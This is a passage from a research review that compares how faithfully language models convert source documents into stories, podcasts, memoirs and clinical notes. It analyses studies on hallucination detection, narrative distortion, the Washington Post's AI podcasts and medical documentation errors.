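The effects don't add up exactly because of rounding. Almost nine-tenths of the 40% improvement in the total came from removing leaked instructions. But the average share of unsupported names, the only direct measure of invention, rose from 4.3% to 7.5%. With 76 stories and no significance test, that rise could be chance.

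Checking names also misses other kinds of error. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM a reporting task based on 300 documents about TikTok litigation and policy in the United States. They found at least one hallucination in 30% of the outputs, but most of these errors involved no invented names or numbers. The models characterized sources in ways the documents did not support, or turned one person's opinion into a general statement. The study did not test stories, but a story with the same errors could get full marks for NoHallucination.

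### Six ways to detect invention

Argese and colleagues chose the name check after applying six detectors to the same stories and examining the results by hand. The crudest detector flagged every capitalized word missing from the paper, including "AI" when the paper spelled out "Artificial Intelligence". Checking only the people and organizations that spaCy recognized removed many false alarms and still caught invented names, but it missed wrong scientific claims, invented datasets and unsupported causal statements.

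A third detector, MIRAGE, rewrites a passage several times and flags ideas that change or disappear between versions. It flagged metaphors, and also plain descriptions that had replaced technical terms.

The researchers also tried two *model judges*, language models prompted to grade another model's output. Each judge read the full paper and the story. Qwen2.5-7B missed some invented affiliations and reported names from the paper as invented. GPT-5.1 came closer to the researchers' judgements, but it flagged harmless background because the paper didn't mention it.

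The last detector, a hybrid, picked out capitalized words, acronyms and numbers in the story and retrieved the most similar sentences from the paper. It flagged a term only if none of those sentences contained it and their similarity fell below a threshold.

The detector raised a false alarm and missed a real error in the same story, about a medical imaging system called HERMES. The story compared the system to Hermes, the Greek messenger god, and the detector wrongly flagged the analogy. Argese and colleagues consider the analogy correct, which would make it a licensed departure. However, the story also calls the system a "swift messenger", which a reader could take as a claim about speed that the paper would need to support. The error it missed was the expansion of "FM" as "flash memory", a kind of computer storage, when it stood for "foundation models", large models that developers can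 adapt to many tasks. The name check in StoryScore would miss this error too, because flash memory is neither a person nor an organization.

The researchers could not find a threshold that fixed one kind of mistake without making the other worse. Their comparison is useful as a list of ways detectors go wrong, but it gives no counts of false alarms or missed errors, so it is weak evidence for ranking the detectors.

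### News stories and summaries of the same articles

*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) reports an experiment close to the paired comparison this question requires. Three small commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrote 2,000 English news articles. For each article, one model wrote both a summary and a story, which produced 1,923 usable pairs. Each story had one of twelve assigned narrators, such as a victim, a perpetrator, a journalist or a neutral observer. The story prompt told the models not to invent facts.

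Each model then judged the texts written by the other two for six kinds of distortion. For stories, the models also decided whether the narrator's point of view justified each change, and the researchers excluded the changes it did justify. The table shows how often the judges found each kind of distortion after these exclusions, averaged over all three.

| Distortion | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|
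| A harmful act loses the person who did it | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| A stated cause becomes a mere sequence of events | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| Perpetrator and victim change places | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Someone's claim becomes plain fact | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Important content is missing | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| New facts or evaluations appear | 41.7% | 54.6% |

The clearest differences are in the first two rows. One article reported that a man had allegedly raped his former partner. In the story, told by a neutral observer, their conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", wording that omits who allegedly committed it. At least one judge also found a distortion of the kinds in the first three rows in 23.5% of stories about diplomacy, trade and sport, compared with 6.0% of the matching summaries.

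Checking for contradictions doesn't catch these changes. In a separate audit of 1,445 stories about more serious events, 883 (61%) contradicted the article. At least one judge found a lost agent, a weakened cause or a reversed role in 34.0% of the other 562, although both judges agreed on only 27 stories. Park and colleagues did not report a contradiction rate for summaries, so it is unclear how much of the 61% is due to genre.

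Of the distortions that clearly increased or reduced the perpetrator's responsibility, 67.4% reduced it. Stories told by neutral observers reduced it 35 times and increased it twice, while those told by bereaved relatives increased it more often than they reduced it.

The lower half of the table is harder to interpret. Summaries show a higher omission rate than stories because of the scoring rules. The judges excused more than half of the omissions they found in stories but were not allowed to excuse any in summaries. Without those excuses, the omission rate for stories would be about two-thirds or higher. Stories added new material more often than summaries, but it is unclear how much more often, because the judges differed from one another far more than the stories differed from the summaries.

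Two other differences could explain part of the gap in agents and causes. The stories averaged 194 words and the summaries 304, so the stories had less room to say who did what and why. The assigned narrator also mattered. The perpetrator narrated about one story in twelve, but those stories contained 28% (239 of 845) of the unjustified distortions that affected the perpetrator. Still, the stories were only a third shorter and lost causes seven times as often, so length alone seems unlikely to explain that difference. The distortions also appeared when the narrator had no stake in the events.

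Park and colleagues also ran rule-based checks that used no model judges. Stories had less than half as many causal connectives per hundred words as summaries, which is consistent with the judges' results. In the same checks, 66% of time expressions in stories did not appear in the article, compared with 12% in summaries. This second result looks less reliable because the prompt required every story to open with a date in a fixed format, and the average story contained fewer than two time expressions.

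Finally, the three researchers independently relabelled 50 cases the judges had disagreed on. They agreed moderately on whether a distortion had occurred, but not on whether the narrator justified it. Of 18 cases where the judges had disagreed about justification, one researcher considered 15 justified and another only 2. Better detectors won't settle such cases, because people disagree about what the genre allows.

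### Interviews, memoirs and law

How faithful a life story looks depends on how much of it researchers check at once. *StorySage* (2025) presents a system that interviews people and writes their autobiographies. The system stores their answers as separate memories, links sentences to those memories and instructs the writing model not to add stories of its own. In tests with simulated users based on four Wikipedia biographies, a model judge found that the interviews supported 97.8% to 99.5% of the autobiographies' claims, depending on the model.

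A simpler system with the same writing rules did about as well on support but much worse on coverage. With GPT-4o, it used 61.7% of the stored memories, compared with 96.2% for the full system, which checks that its writing plan includes every memory.

Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, checked whole scenes and got much worse results. The study began with 366 first-person entries that AI models had written about her life without receiving any record of it. In a follow-up closer to genre conversion, GPT-5.4 received excerpts from her memoirs and other records and was told to use only material they corroborated. A model judge could confirm the central scene in only 10 of 60 entries. Another 26 placed an unsupported scene in a real setting or among real people, and 24 had no basis in the excerpts. Without excerpts, the same model produced no confirmed scenes.

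The evidence is weak because the only subject is also the researcher, and some of the unconfirmed scenes may have happened. But it shows how scoring claims separately can overstate faithfulness. An entry may get the employer, the city and a colleague's name right and still describe a conversation that never took place.

Dividing an account into scenes may also damage the links between events. In *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini to retell 82 interviews with members of diaspora communities, both as one continuous narrative and as six separate scenes. Like the news stories, the scenes lost more of these links. On a five-point scale, a model judge gave the scenes 3.03 for preserving the order and causes of events and the continuous version 4.48. The two scored almost equally on keeping embellishment within the limits of the testimony.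 However, the scene-writing system also received extra historical background and divided the work among several model calls, and the researchers have not yet had people check the judge's ratings.

The source also affects which inventions are acceptable. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling* (2024) uses stories to teach legal doctrines. Under one doctrine, people are responsible for outcomes they knew were very likely, even if they did not intend them. In the story about it, Mike falls into a pit, and John's liability depends on whether John knew this would happen. The doctrine applies to anyone, so inventing John and Mike doesn't misrepresent it. If a story were based on a real judgment, however, readers could mistake an invented defendant for a party to the case.

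### Why stories might invite invention

The simplest explanation for invented details is that stories need material the source does not supply. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes a user who gave GPT-3.5 a bare plot that included buying a scarf. The model wrote 679 words, using almost every detail and adding thoughts, feelings, a quivering voice and narrowing eyes. *StoryLens*, which rewrites fiction, accepts an added smell of baking bread because it fits the story's world. A model that treats a research paper the same way could easily invent habits and conversations for the researchers.

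The temperature setting may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a higher temperature makes output more varied but less factually reliable. This fits Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that summaries overgeneralized less at temperature zero. Temperature can explain a difference in faithfulness between stories and summaries only if someone uses a higher temperature for the stories.

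Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, found that hallucinated outputs in popular benchmarks had more narrative features than accurate ones. But this does not show that asking for a narrative makes a model hallucinate.

#### Changing the models from inside

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for a causal link by disabling parts of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each time, they disabled either one *attention head*, which moves information between words, or a quarter of one *MLP block*, which processes the information at each word. They replaced the part's output with its average output, so that it no longer responded to the particular text.

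The researchers measured how much disabling each component of a model reduced its creativity on two story-writing tests. One test scored how sharply the meaning shifted from sentence to sentence, and the other used GPT-4 as a judge. For each model, they then took the ten components whose loss reduced creativity most and disabled them one at a time while the model answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and real search queries from Natural Questions.

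Several of the ten, when disabled, improved accuracy much more than 200 randomly chosen components did. Disabling them barely affected how well the models predicted ordinary text, and answers stayed about the same length, so general damage or shorter answers probably don't explain the gains. But only some of the ten stood out from the random ones, which suggests that the mechanisms behind creativity and errors only partly overlap.

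In a second experiment, the researchers used *steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. They gave each model 50 sets of three words and asked for a conventional story and an unconventional one based on each set. They used the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of story as a *creativity direction*. Steering strongly away from creativity raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 50.2% to 54.2% in one model and from 45.0% to 50.0% in the other. Steering equally strongly towards it lowered accuracy to 44.0% and 33.8%.

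The researchers also compared the creativity direction with a *hallucination direction*, derived from the difference between wrong and right answers. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. As a control, they used a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews, which should be unrelated to creativity. Its similarity to the creativity direction was −0.07 in Llama but −0.46 in Qwen, which makes the control less convincing for Qwen.

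Some of the gains in accuracy may also come from better formatting. Glazer and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched an accepted answer exactly. One question asked in which decade of the 17th century the New Model Army was created. Qwen first answered "1645", which is the right year but was marked wrong. With one component disabled, it answered "1640s" and was marked correct. Formatting doesn't explain all of the gains, because other examples correct real errors, such as naming Italy as the host of the 2006 football World Cup.

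Glazer and colleagues tested two small models on trivia and search questions, which is limited evidence for their conclusion that the trade-off between creativity and accuracy is built into how current models work. The questions came without a source document, so the experiments measured how well the models recalled facts, not how faithfully they rewrote a text. The team derived the creativity direction by comparing unconventional stories with conventional ones, so it cannot show what happens when a user asks for a story instead of a summary. A model writing a conventional story about a paper might not move in that direction at all.

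## Documents and news articles turned into podcasts

People listening to a podcast about a report accept less invention than readers of a short story do. Even if they know the two hosts aren't real, they expect what the hosts say about the report to come from it. In the main study of AI-written podcast scripts, the highest average faithfulness score for any model was 3.89 out of 5. *The Washington Post* released an AI podcast feature after more than two-thirds of its scripts had failed internal tests. Neither case includes scores for summaries of the same sources, so it is unclear how much of the problem is due to the podcast format.

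### Grading a script turn by turn

Google's NotebookLM made this kind of podcast popular. A user uploads documents, and the software produces a conversation about them between two synthetic voices. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) describes NotebookLM's script for "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current language models. The script mentioned ChatGPT as part of the 2017 paper's legacy, which is true but cannot have come from that paper, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

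The researchers count the remark as unfaithful, but whether it would mislead listeners depends on the phrasing. "Years later, this design led to ChatGPT" sounds like the host's background knowledge, which many listeners would expect in a discussion of a famous paper. "The paper shows how this leads to ChatGPT" would credit the paper with something it doesn't contain.

For their main experiment, Dutta and colleagues tested language models directly, without NotebookLM. They collected 1,500 documents of 2 to 50 pages, with 300 each of academic papers, legal documents, policy reports, companies' annual reports and medical articles. Five models turned them into scripts in which a host asks engaging questions and an expert answers from the document.

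GPT-4o then acted as a model judge and graded every turn from 1 to 5 against the document. A script's score is the average grade of its turns, where *r* is the grade of one turn and *m* is the number of turns:

score = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ) / *m*

The researchers later gave human annotators the same scale with these definitions:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The document explicitly supports every claim and question |
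| 4 | It explicitly supports the core claims, and the turn adds only very minor inferences |
| 3 | The turn has some connection to the document but includes unsupported claims, applications or examples |
| 2 | The turn makes several significant unsupported claims |
| 1 | The turn contradicts the document or has nothing to do with it |

GPT-4o's own scripts scored highest, at 3.89. Qwen2.5-32B came second at 3.75, and Qwen2.5-14B came last at 3.55. The two largest open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, did no better than Qwen2.5-32B.

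The kind of document mattered more than the model. Across all five models, scripts averaged 3.38 for academic papers and 4.05 for policy reports, a gap about twice as wide as that between the best and worst models. The researchers suggest that what a model has already learned affects how closely it follows a document. The ChatGPT remark fits this explanation, since models have learned a lot about that paper from other sources. But the researchers didn't test the explanation, and scripts for academic papers may also score low because it is hard to explain the papers in conversation without adding examples.

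The judge graded coverage separately, giving each whole script one score. GPT-4o averaged 4.81, Qwen2.5-72B 4.37, and Llama-3.3-70B only 2.75. Llama's scripts were about as faithful to the source as Qwen's but left out more of the important content.

#### What an average of 3.89 can mean

A script could score 3.89 if nearly every turn was "mostly grounded", or if just over a quarter of its turns contradicted or ignored the document and the rest were perfect. So nobody can convert the average into an error rate to compare with Vectara's rates for summaries.

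The average also mixes host questions with factual turns. The expert is supposed to keep to the document and the host to keep the conversation moving, but both count equally towards the score. "Welcome back, I've been looking forward to this one" has nothing to do with the document, so a strict annotator could give it the same grade as a false claim about the findings. Annotators were instructed to penalize conversational embellishments, so some of the lost points may be for departures that the design allows. Separate averages for hosts and experts would have shown how many.

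The scores may be too generous in other respects, because checking whether the source supports each turn does not detect a shift of emphasis like the one in the Tarnley memo.

#### Checking the judge

Ten students graded 328 turns from 30 documents. Their agreement was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o's grades had an average correlation of 0.63 with theirs, ranging from 0.59 for financial documents to 0.68 for policy reports. The best of six older automatic metrics, which measures how many of a turn's words also appear in the document, reached 0.43. The other five ranged from 0.14 to 0.28.

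A correlation of 0.63 means that GPT-4o's grades account for about 40% of the variation in the human grades. The correlation would be the same if GPT-4o graded every turn a full point too low, so the ranking of models is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. GPT-4o's possible bias toward its own scripts looks small, because Qwen2.5-72B also scored GPT-4o's scripts higher than its own when it was the judge.

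All five models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones. The study also did not include summaries as a control, so the score of 3.38 for academic papers may reflect how models handle academic papers in general rather than the podcast format.

### Catching and repairing unfaithful turns

Dutta and colleagues also built a method, *catch-n-repair*, for correcting a script while a model is writing it. The method needs a detector small enough to run after every turn, and training that detector takes many examples of unfaithful turns.

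The researchers told Llama-3.1-70B to write podcasts that drew on general knowledge, followed tangents and added plausible details. The same model then graded each turn, and those with a grade of 4 or 5 were used as examples of faithful text and the rest as examples of unfaithful text. Almost two-thirds of the turns were graded faithful (17,561, against 9,436 unfaithful), even though the prompt had encouraged the model to go beyond the documents.

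The researchers then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to classify a single turn as "faithful" or "unfaithful" to a document. To save computing power, they shortened very long documents so that each input stayed within 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words). The detector could therefore wrongly flag a turn whose support was in the text they removed.

On 3,039 turns from documents it had not seen, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 79.9% for faithful turns and 67.3% for the 1,066 unfaithful ones. These figures imply that it caught about 73% of the unfaithful turns and that about 38% of the turns it flagged were faithful. Llama-3.1-70B labeled the turns as faithful or unfaithful, so the labels include any mistakes that model made.

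The detector then works alongside the model that writes the podcast:

1. The writing model produces one turn.
2. The detector compares the turn with the document.
3. If the detector flags the turn, the writing model rewrites it, with instructions to use only facts the document states and keep the conversation natural.
4. The rewritten turn goes into the script without a second check, and the writing model starts on the next turn.

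The method doesn't need access to the writing model's internals, so it works with commercial models such as GPT-4o. The researchers repair each turn immediately because later turns can build on an invented claim. This reasoning is plausible, but they didn't compare immediate repair with repairing a finished script.

They tested the method on 40 documents, 20 from the original five fields and 20 from unrelated areas such as exam evaluations and business practices. The table gives GPT-4o's grades for three of the five models, before and after repair.

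| Writing model | Documents | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original fields | 4.2 → 4.4 | 4.9 → 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | New fields | 4.0 → 4.4 | 4.7 → 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original fields | 4.1 → 4.2 | 3.8 → 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | New fields | 3.7 → 4.1 | 3.4 → 3.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Original fields | 4.2 → 4.3 | 2.8 → 3.1 |

Faithfulness rose for all five models, by about 5% on average in the original fields and 10% in the new ones. Coverage usually fell by 0.2 or less, though it fell by 0.3 for Qwen2.5-14B in the original fields and rose by 0.3 for Llama. With 20 documents in each group and no significance test, the smallest changes could be due to chance. The improvement does not depend on using GPT-4o as the judge, since GPT-4o's own average gain was 0.45 when Qwen2.5-72B graded and 0.30 when GPT-4o did.

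It is less clear how much of the gain a listener would notice. The paper's example of a repair comes from a podcast about an environmental science coursework handout. In the original turn, the host called the subject critical and asked why it is so important to understand human impacts on the environment. In the rewrite, the host introduced the document as environmental science education with a focus on human impacts. That is closer to the handout, but the host had said nothing false about it in the original turn. If many repairs were like this one, the scores rose partly because the host asked narrower questions.

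### The Washington Post's personal podcasts

In December 2025 the *Post* added "Your Personal Podcast" to its mobile app. The software picks about four news stories to suit the user, and two AI hosts chat about each for less than two minutes, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. Bailey Kattleman, the *Post*'s head of product, told Chappell (2025) that one language model turns an article into a short script, a second checks the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads the result (*Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts*).

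Within two days, staff had found errors that this check missed. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, cites four people who described them. Some were mispronunciations, but others were far more serious, such as quotations that were invented or credited to the wrong people. The podcasts also inserted commentary, sometimes presenting a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. That error is particularly damaging in news, where reporters quote people partly to avoid taking sides.

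The Washington Post knew about the problems before the release. Three days after the first report, *‘Iterate through’: Why The Washington Post launched an error-ridden AI product* (Tani, 2025) described an internal review of three rounds of tests, in which testers marked between 68% and 84% of the scripts as not publishable.

These percentages are not error rates. To find as many problems as possible, the *Post* told testers to fail any doubtful script "as a precaution". Some scripts may also have failed for reasons other than unfaithfulness, since Digiday reports that the paper scored the tone of the voices and how engaging the podcast was, as well as accuracy and attribution. Still, testers who knew the paper's standards were unwilling to publish most of the scripts.

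The review concluded that further small changes to the prompts probably wouldn't help much and could add risk. The product team recommended releasing the podcast anyway, with a label warning that it could contain errors, and promised to keep working with the newsroom on the remaining problems.

A spokesperson told Tani that the podcast was a beta version, and that companies build digital products by testing them with customers before a full launch. A note in the app advised listeners to "verify information" against the original articles. But the feature is meant for people who would rather listen than read, and few of them will look up each quotation. The union for the paper's journalists pointed out that the *Post* corrects errors in its stories, and asked why it would support technology "held to a different, lower standard".

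Before the launch, Vineet Khosla, the paper's chief technology officer, described this disagreement in an interview with The Rebooting, a podcast about the media business. He said that technology companies do not treat getting something slightly wrong as the end of the world, whereas people in the media often do. His description of the two cultures is fair, but an invented quotation is more than a slight error.

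In February 2026, the *Post* laid off more than a third of its employees and eliminated almost all of its audio department, according to Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs*. In May, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026) described the paper as still experimenting with personalized AI podcasts.

### How a conversation could produce these errors

Tani's reports describe what went wrong at the *Post* but not why. The best clues come from *AI-generated podcasts* (Rettberg, 2025), a media scholar's close reading of the podcasts NotebookLM made from a handful of unusual documents. The study doesn't measure error rates, and the *Post* built its own system, so any link between the two is inference.

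#### The demand for a good quotation

Rettberg uploaded an empty PDF and generated 20 podcasts from it. In one, the hosts read parts of a hidden template aloud, including an instruction to use a detail or quote that listeners would find "memorable or surprising". In another, a host read out an invented excerpt: "The conduit must remain obscured, lest its resonance disrupt the delicate balance." In a third, the supposed quotation was "xx", which the hosts then discussed as a mysterious recurring motif.

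A template like this requires a quotation even when the source has no good one. If the *Post*'s prompts contained a similar request, that could explain its invented quotations. The cause would then be the instruction rather than the conversational format, and a summary prompt with the same instruction might lead to as many invented quotations.

Invented quotations also occur in news outside podcasts. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, records that *The New York Times* attributed a quotation to the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was an AI-generated summary of his views. The summary may have been fair, but the newspaper was wrong to present its wording as his. This mistake is easier to make in speech, because quotation marks can't be heard. When a host says "and the senator's like, this bill is dead", listeners can't tell whether the host is quoting or paraphrasing.

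A host may also change a real quotation from the source. Rettberg uploaded a blog post, written in African American Vernacular English, that said a rapper would never be "the Beyonce of rap". The podcast changed this to standard American English: "No way he's the Beyoncé of anything". The change altered the blogger's voice and broadened the claim.

#### Two voices and their reactions

News articles use phrases such as "the minister said" to show who is making a claim. In a podcast with two hosts, one of them has to say each sentence. If one host drops "the minister said" and the other replies "exactly", the minister's claim sounds like something both hosts believe. NotebookLM's hosts constantly interject "right", "yeah" and "exactly". On a newspaper's podcast, the hosts also seem to speak for the paper, which may be how a source's opinion became the *Post*'s position, although nobody has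 tested this. The second host can't be the whole explanation, because attributions often disappeared from summaries too in the news experiment by Park, Yang and Vaniushkina.

The host's questions can also assume things that the source doesn't support. A host might ask about the Tarnley trial, "So why did free fares get so many people back on the bus?" The question assumes that free fares caused the rise, but according to the report, this could not be established. The model writing the expert's answer must then either correct the host, which spoils the friendly mood, or give reasons that aren't in the report.

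Hosts also need something to react to. Rettberg gave NotebookLM a chemistry textbook from 1817 in which a patient teacher corrects her pupils and builds each point on the last. The podcast hosts picked out a few topics and called them "mind blowing", with little connection between them. They were enthusiastic about everything she uploaded and never critical of it. When every fact gets the same excitement, listeners cannot tell which ones matter most in the source, and an unexciting finding, such as flat evening ridership, may be left out of the script. The commentary in the *Post*'s podcasts could have come from the same need to react.

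In *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators*, a small feasibility study, specialists in medical education who listened to NotebookLM podcasts warned that the content might feel oversimplified. This was an impression, and they did not count qualifications missing from the podcasts.

#### Explaining things to outsiders

Rettberg uploaded Norwegian papers from a faculty board meeting at the University of Bergen, and the podcast hosts told listeners that student fees were the largest part of its income. This was the most serious factual error she found. The claim may be true of many American universities, but public universities in Norway charge European students no tuition and get most of their income from the government. The hosts also placed the university "here in the US".

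The model probably used what it knew about American universities to explain a budget to an imagined American listener. A summary for the same listener could go wrong in the same way, since Pu and Demberg's lay summaries also included more names that weren't in the source than the expert summaries did.

#### One small comparison with a summary

One of the sources Rettberg gave NotebookLM was a rude Norwegian joke that depends on a word meaning both "mouse" and "vagina". She asked for a written summary before the podcast. Both versions missed the pun, so the podcast format didn't cause that error. But only the podcast began by claiming that "one of our listeners" had sent the joke in. This invented listener fits the genre, since radio and podcast hosts often read out messages from their audience.

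A single joke can't support a general conclusion, but the comparison is easy to repeat on a larger scale. The same model could turn the same news articles into a written summary, a briefing for one voice and a conversation between two hosts, all of equal length. If invented quotations were as common in the briefing as in the conversation, the second host would not be the cause. Both spoken versions have an audience, since Kattleman told Chappell that some of the *Post*'s listeners want a straight briefing and others something more conversational.

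## Records turned into structured notes and patient letters

Mistakes in a medical record can injure someone, so even a low error rate matters. In a study of 450 clinical notes written from consultations, about 1.5% of sentences were not supported by the consultation, but doctors judged that nearly half of these errors could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. When GPT-4 rewrote hospital discharge letters for patients, about a quarter of the sentences were its own additions, and most versions left out 11 of 72 points that mattered for safety. Neither study scored an ordinary summary of the same source, so they can't show how much of the loss comes from the genre.

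### From consultation to clinical note

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, mostly using GPT-4 to write notes from mock primary care consultations. Each experiment covered 25 consultations. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

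Any sentence in the note that the transcript did not support counted as a hallucination, whether it invented a detail or contradicted the transcript. An error counted as *major* if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
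| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

The doctors classed 82 of the hallucinations as fabrications. Another 56 denied something clinically relevant, 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that the transcript did not support. The denials worried the researchers most. They contradicted what people had said in the consultation and appeared mainly in the plan, the part of the note that lists next steps for the patient and other doctors.

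There were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a doctor who checks a note only for invented details will miss most of the major errors. The paper stresses instead that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. The 3.45% omission rate also makes coverage look better than it was, because it is a share of all transcript sentences, including those that didn't belong in a note.

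Asgari and colleagues describe their hallucination rate of 1.47% as similar to published rates for general summaries, citing Vectara's ranking. But their rate can't be compared with Vectara's 2% to 11%, because it is a share of sentences, while Vectara reports the share of summaries that contain an unsupported statement. The average note had 29 sentences, so if no note had more than one hallucination, 42% of the notes had one. The true share is probably lower, since some notes must have had several.

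The researchers, who all worked for Tortus AI, a company with a note-writing product, report that their best prompts led to fewer errors per note than doctors make. They took the doctors' rate from an earlier study, which found one error and four omissions per note. Their own experiment with clinicians' notes is a better comparison. In it, the clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model but omitted less.

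The choice of prompt greatly affected the number of errors. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions in 25 notes, compared with 4 and 24 when GPT-4 wrote the note directly from the transcript. A later prompt for direct writing reduced the counts to 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions.

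The high share of serious errors may not be unique to this study. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, applied the same criteria and classified 10 of 19 hallucinations as major, including 5 of the 6 fabrications.

### When an inference counts as an error

Reported hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The studies differ in the models and records they use, and also in how they define hallucination. Doctors write notes partly to interpret what a patient has told them, so a strict checker may count the interpretation as invented.

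Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that strict checking badly misjudges *SOAP notes*. This standard kind of note has four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), what the examination finds (objective), what the doctor thinks is wrong (assessment), and what happens next (plan). They propose sorting each claim in a note by its relation to the transcript:

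| Tier | Relation | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct statement | The patient reports a headache, and the note records one | Supported |
| 2a | Paraphrase | "Pain after every meal" becomes "postprandial pain" | Supported |
| 2b | Brand or generic name | Glucophage becomes metformin | Supported |
| 3 | Clinical inference | Burning stomach pain and antacid use become "likely" peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
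| 4 | Speculation | "No family history" becomes a family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5 | Contradiction | A patient who denies drinking gets an alcohol-related entry | Hallucinated |

(The tier 4 example is really a contradiction too.)

The researchers tested the definition on notes from 100 consultations. A model judge that accepted only explicitly stated claims classed 35.2% of claims as hallucinated. A second judge, which used the new definition and could look up medical terms and drug names, classed 9.1% as hallucinated, compared with 10.4% for human annotators.

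Much of this drop didn't require a new definition of faithfulness. The first judge flagged "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. The source plainly implies both, so any sensible entailment check would accept them. Only tier 3 changes what counts as faithful, and the paper doesn't report how much of the 26-point drop came from it. The close match with the human rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two judges can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same claims.

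#### What the looser definition lets through

The paper prints one consultation and its note in full, so readers can check the definition against a real case. A man with burning stomach pain says he smoked for about fifteen years. The note records a "15 pack-year history", the equivalent of a pack a day for fifteen years, though he never said how much he smoked. This matters because doctors use pack-years to decide who should be screened for lung cancer. The note also lists his age as 54, which is not in the transcript.

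The doctor in the transcript orders tests, including one for a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but names no diagnosis. The note's assessment lists "Peptic ulcer disease" without the "likely" that appears in the paper's example of an acceptable inference. The second judge accepted this entry, although it strengthens a reasonable suspicion into a diagnosis.

The judge also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as the standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. It accepted advice in the plan to consider a specialist referral, on the grounds that guidelines recommend this if symptoms persist. The advice may be medically sound, but a plan records what the doctor decided, so the next doctor to read it will believe that the first had considered a referral.

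The paper's list of judgements for this note doesn't include the age or the pack-years. It includes two claims that both judges rejected, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither is in the printed note. So the example gives little reason to trust the looser judge to catch errors that sound plausible.

Plausible errors are common. *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* describes a model that extracted clinical clues from interview notes. The notes did not support some of the information in 13.4% of the clues from English translations and 30.2% of those from the Korean originals. The model sometimes added a sleep problem that was not in the notes for a patient with depression, or recorded persistent symptoms as a past diagnosis. A clinician might find either inference reasonable even though it could be false.

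#### Keeping inferences in view

A better solution is to count inferences separately. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* (Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues, 2026) did this in a small audit of discharge reports from rehabilitation wards, some written by GPT-5.2 and some by doctors. Of 1,190 clinical phrases, 71.3% were explicitly supported by the patient's records, 19.7% were deductions that a clinician could reasonably make, and 9.0% were hallucinations. With all three figures, readers can use an error rate of 9.0%, or 28.7% if they count the deductions as errors.

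The audit covered only ten reports, and its most striking result, that 22.6% of the phrases in doctors' reports were hallucinations, comes from two of them. Doctors who had treated the patients may also have included things they knew but nobody had written down, which an auditor working from the records would have to count as unsupported.

### Letters that patients can read

A hospital discharge letter is usually written to tell another doctor what happened and what to do next. Rewriting it for the patient changes the audience and the purpose, so that task is a clearer case of genre conversion than writing up a consultation.

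In *What's Going On With Me*, Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues (2025) wrote three fictional discharge letters about high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney disease, each containing 24 safety points. Half of the points were facts or instructions, such as which tablet to take, and half were explanations, such as why the patient needs a test. GPT-4 rewrote each letter five times in German.

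The new letters were easier to read, scoring around 60 on the Flesch scale, where 100 is easiest, compared with around 40 for the originals. Medical terms appeared in 15.3% of sentences, down from 60.4% in the originals, and the letters explained most of the remaining terms.

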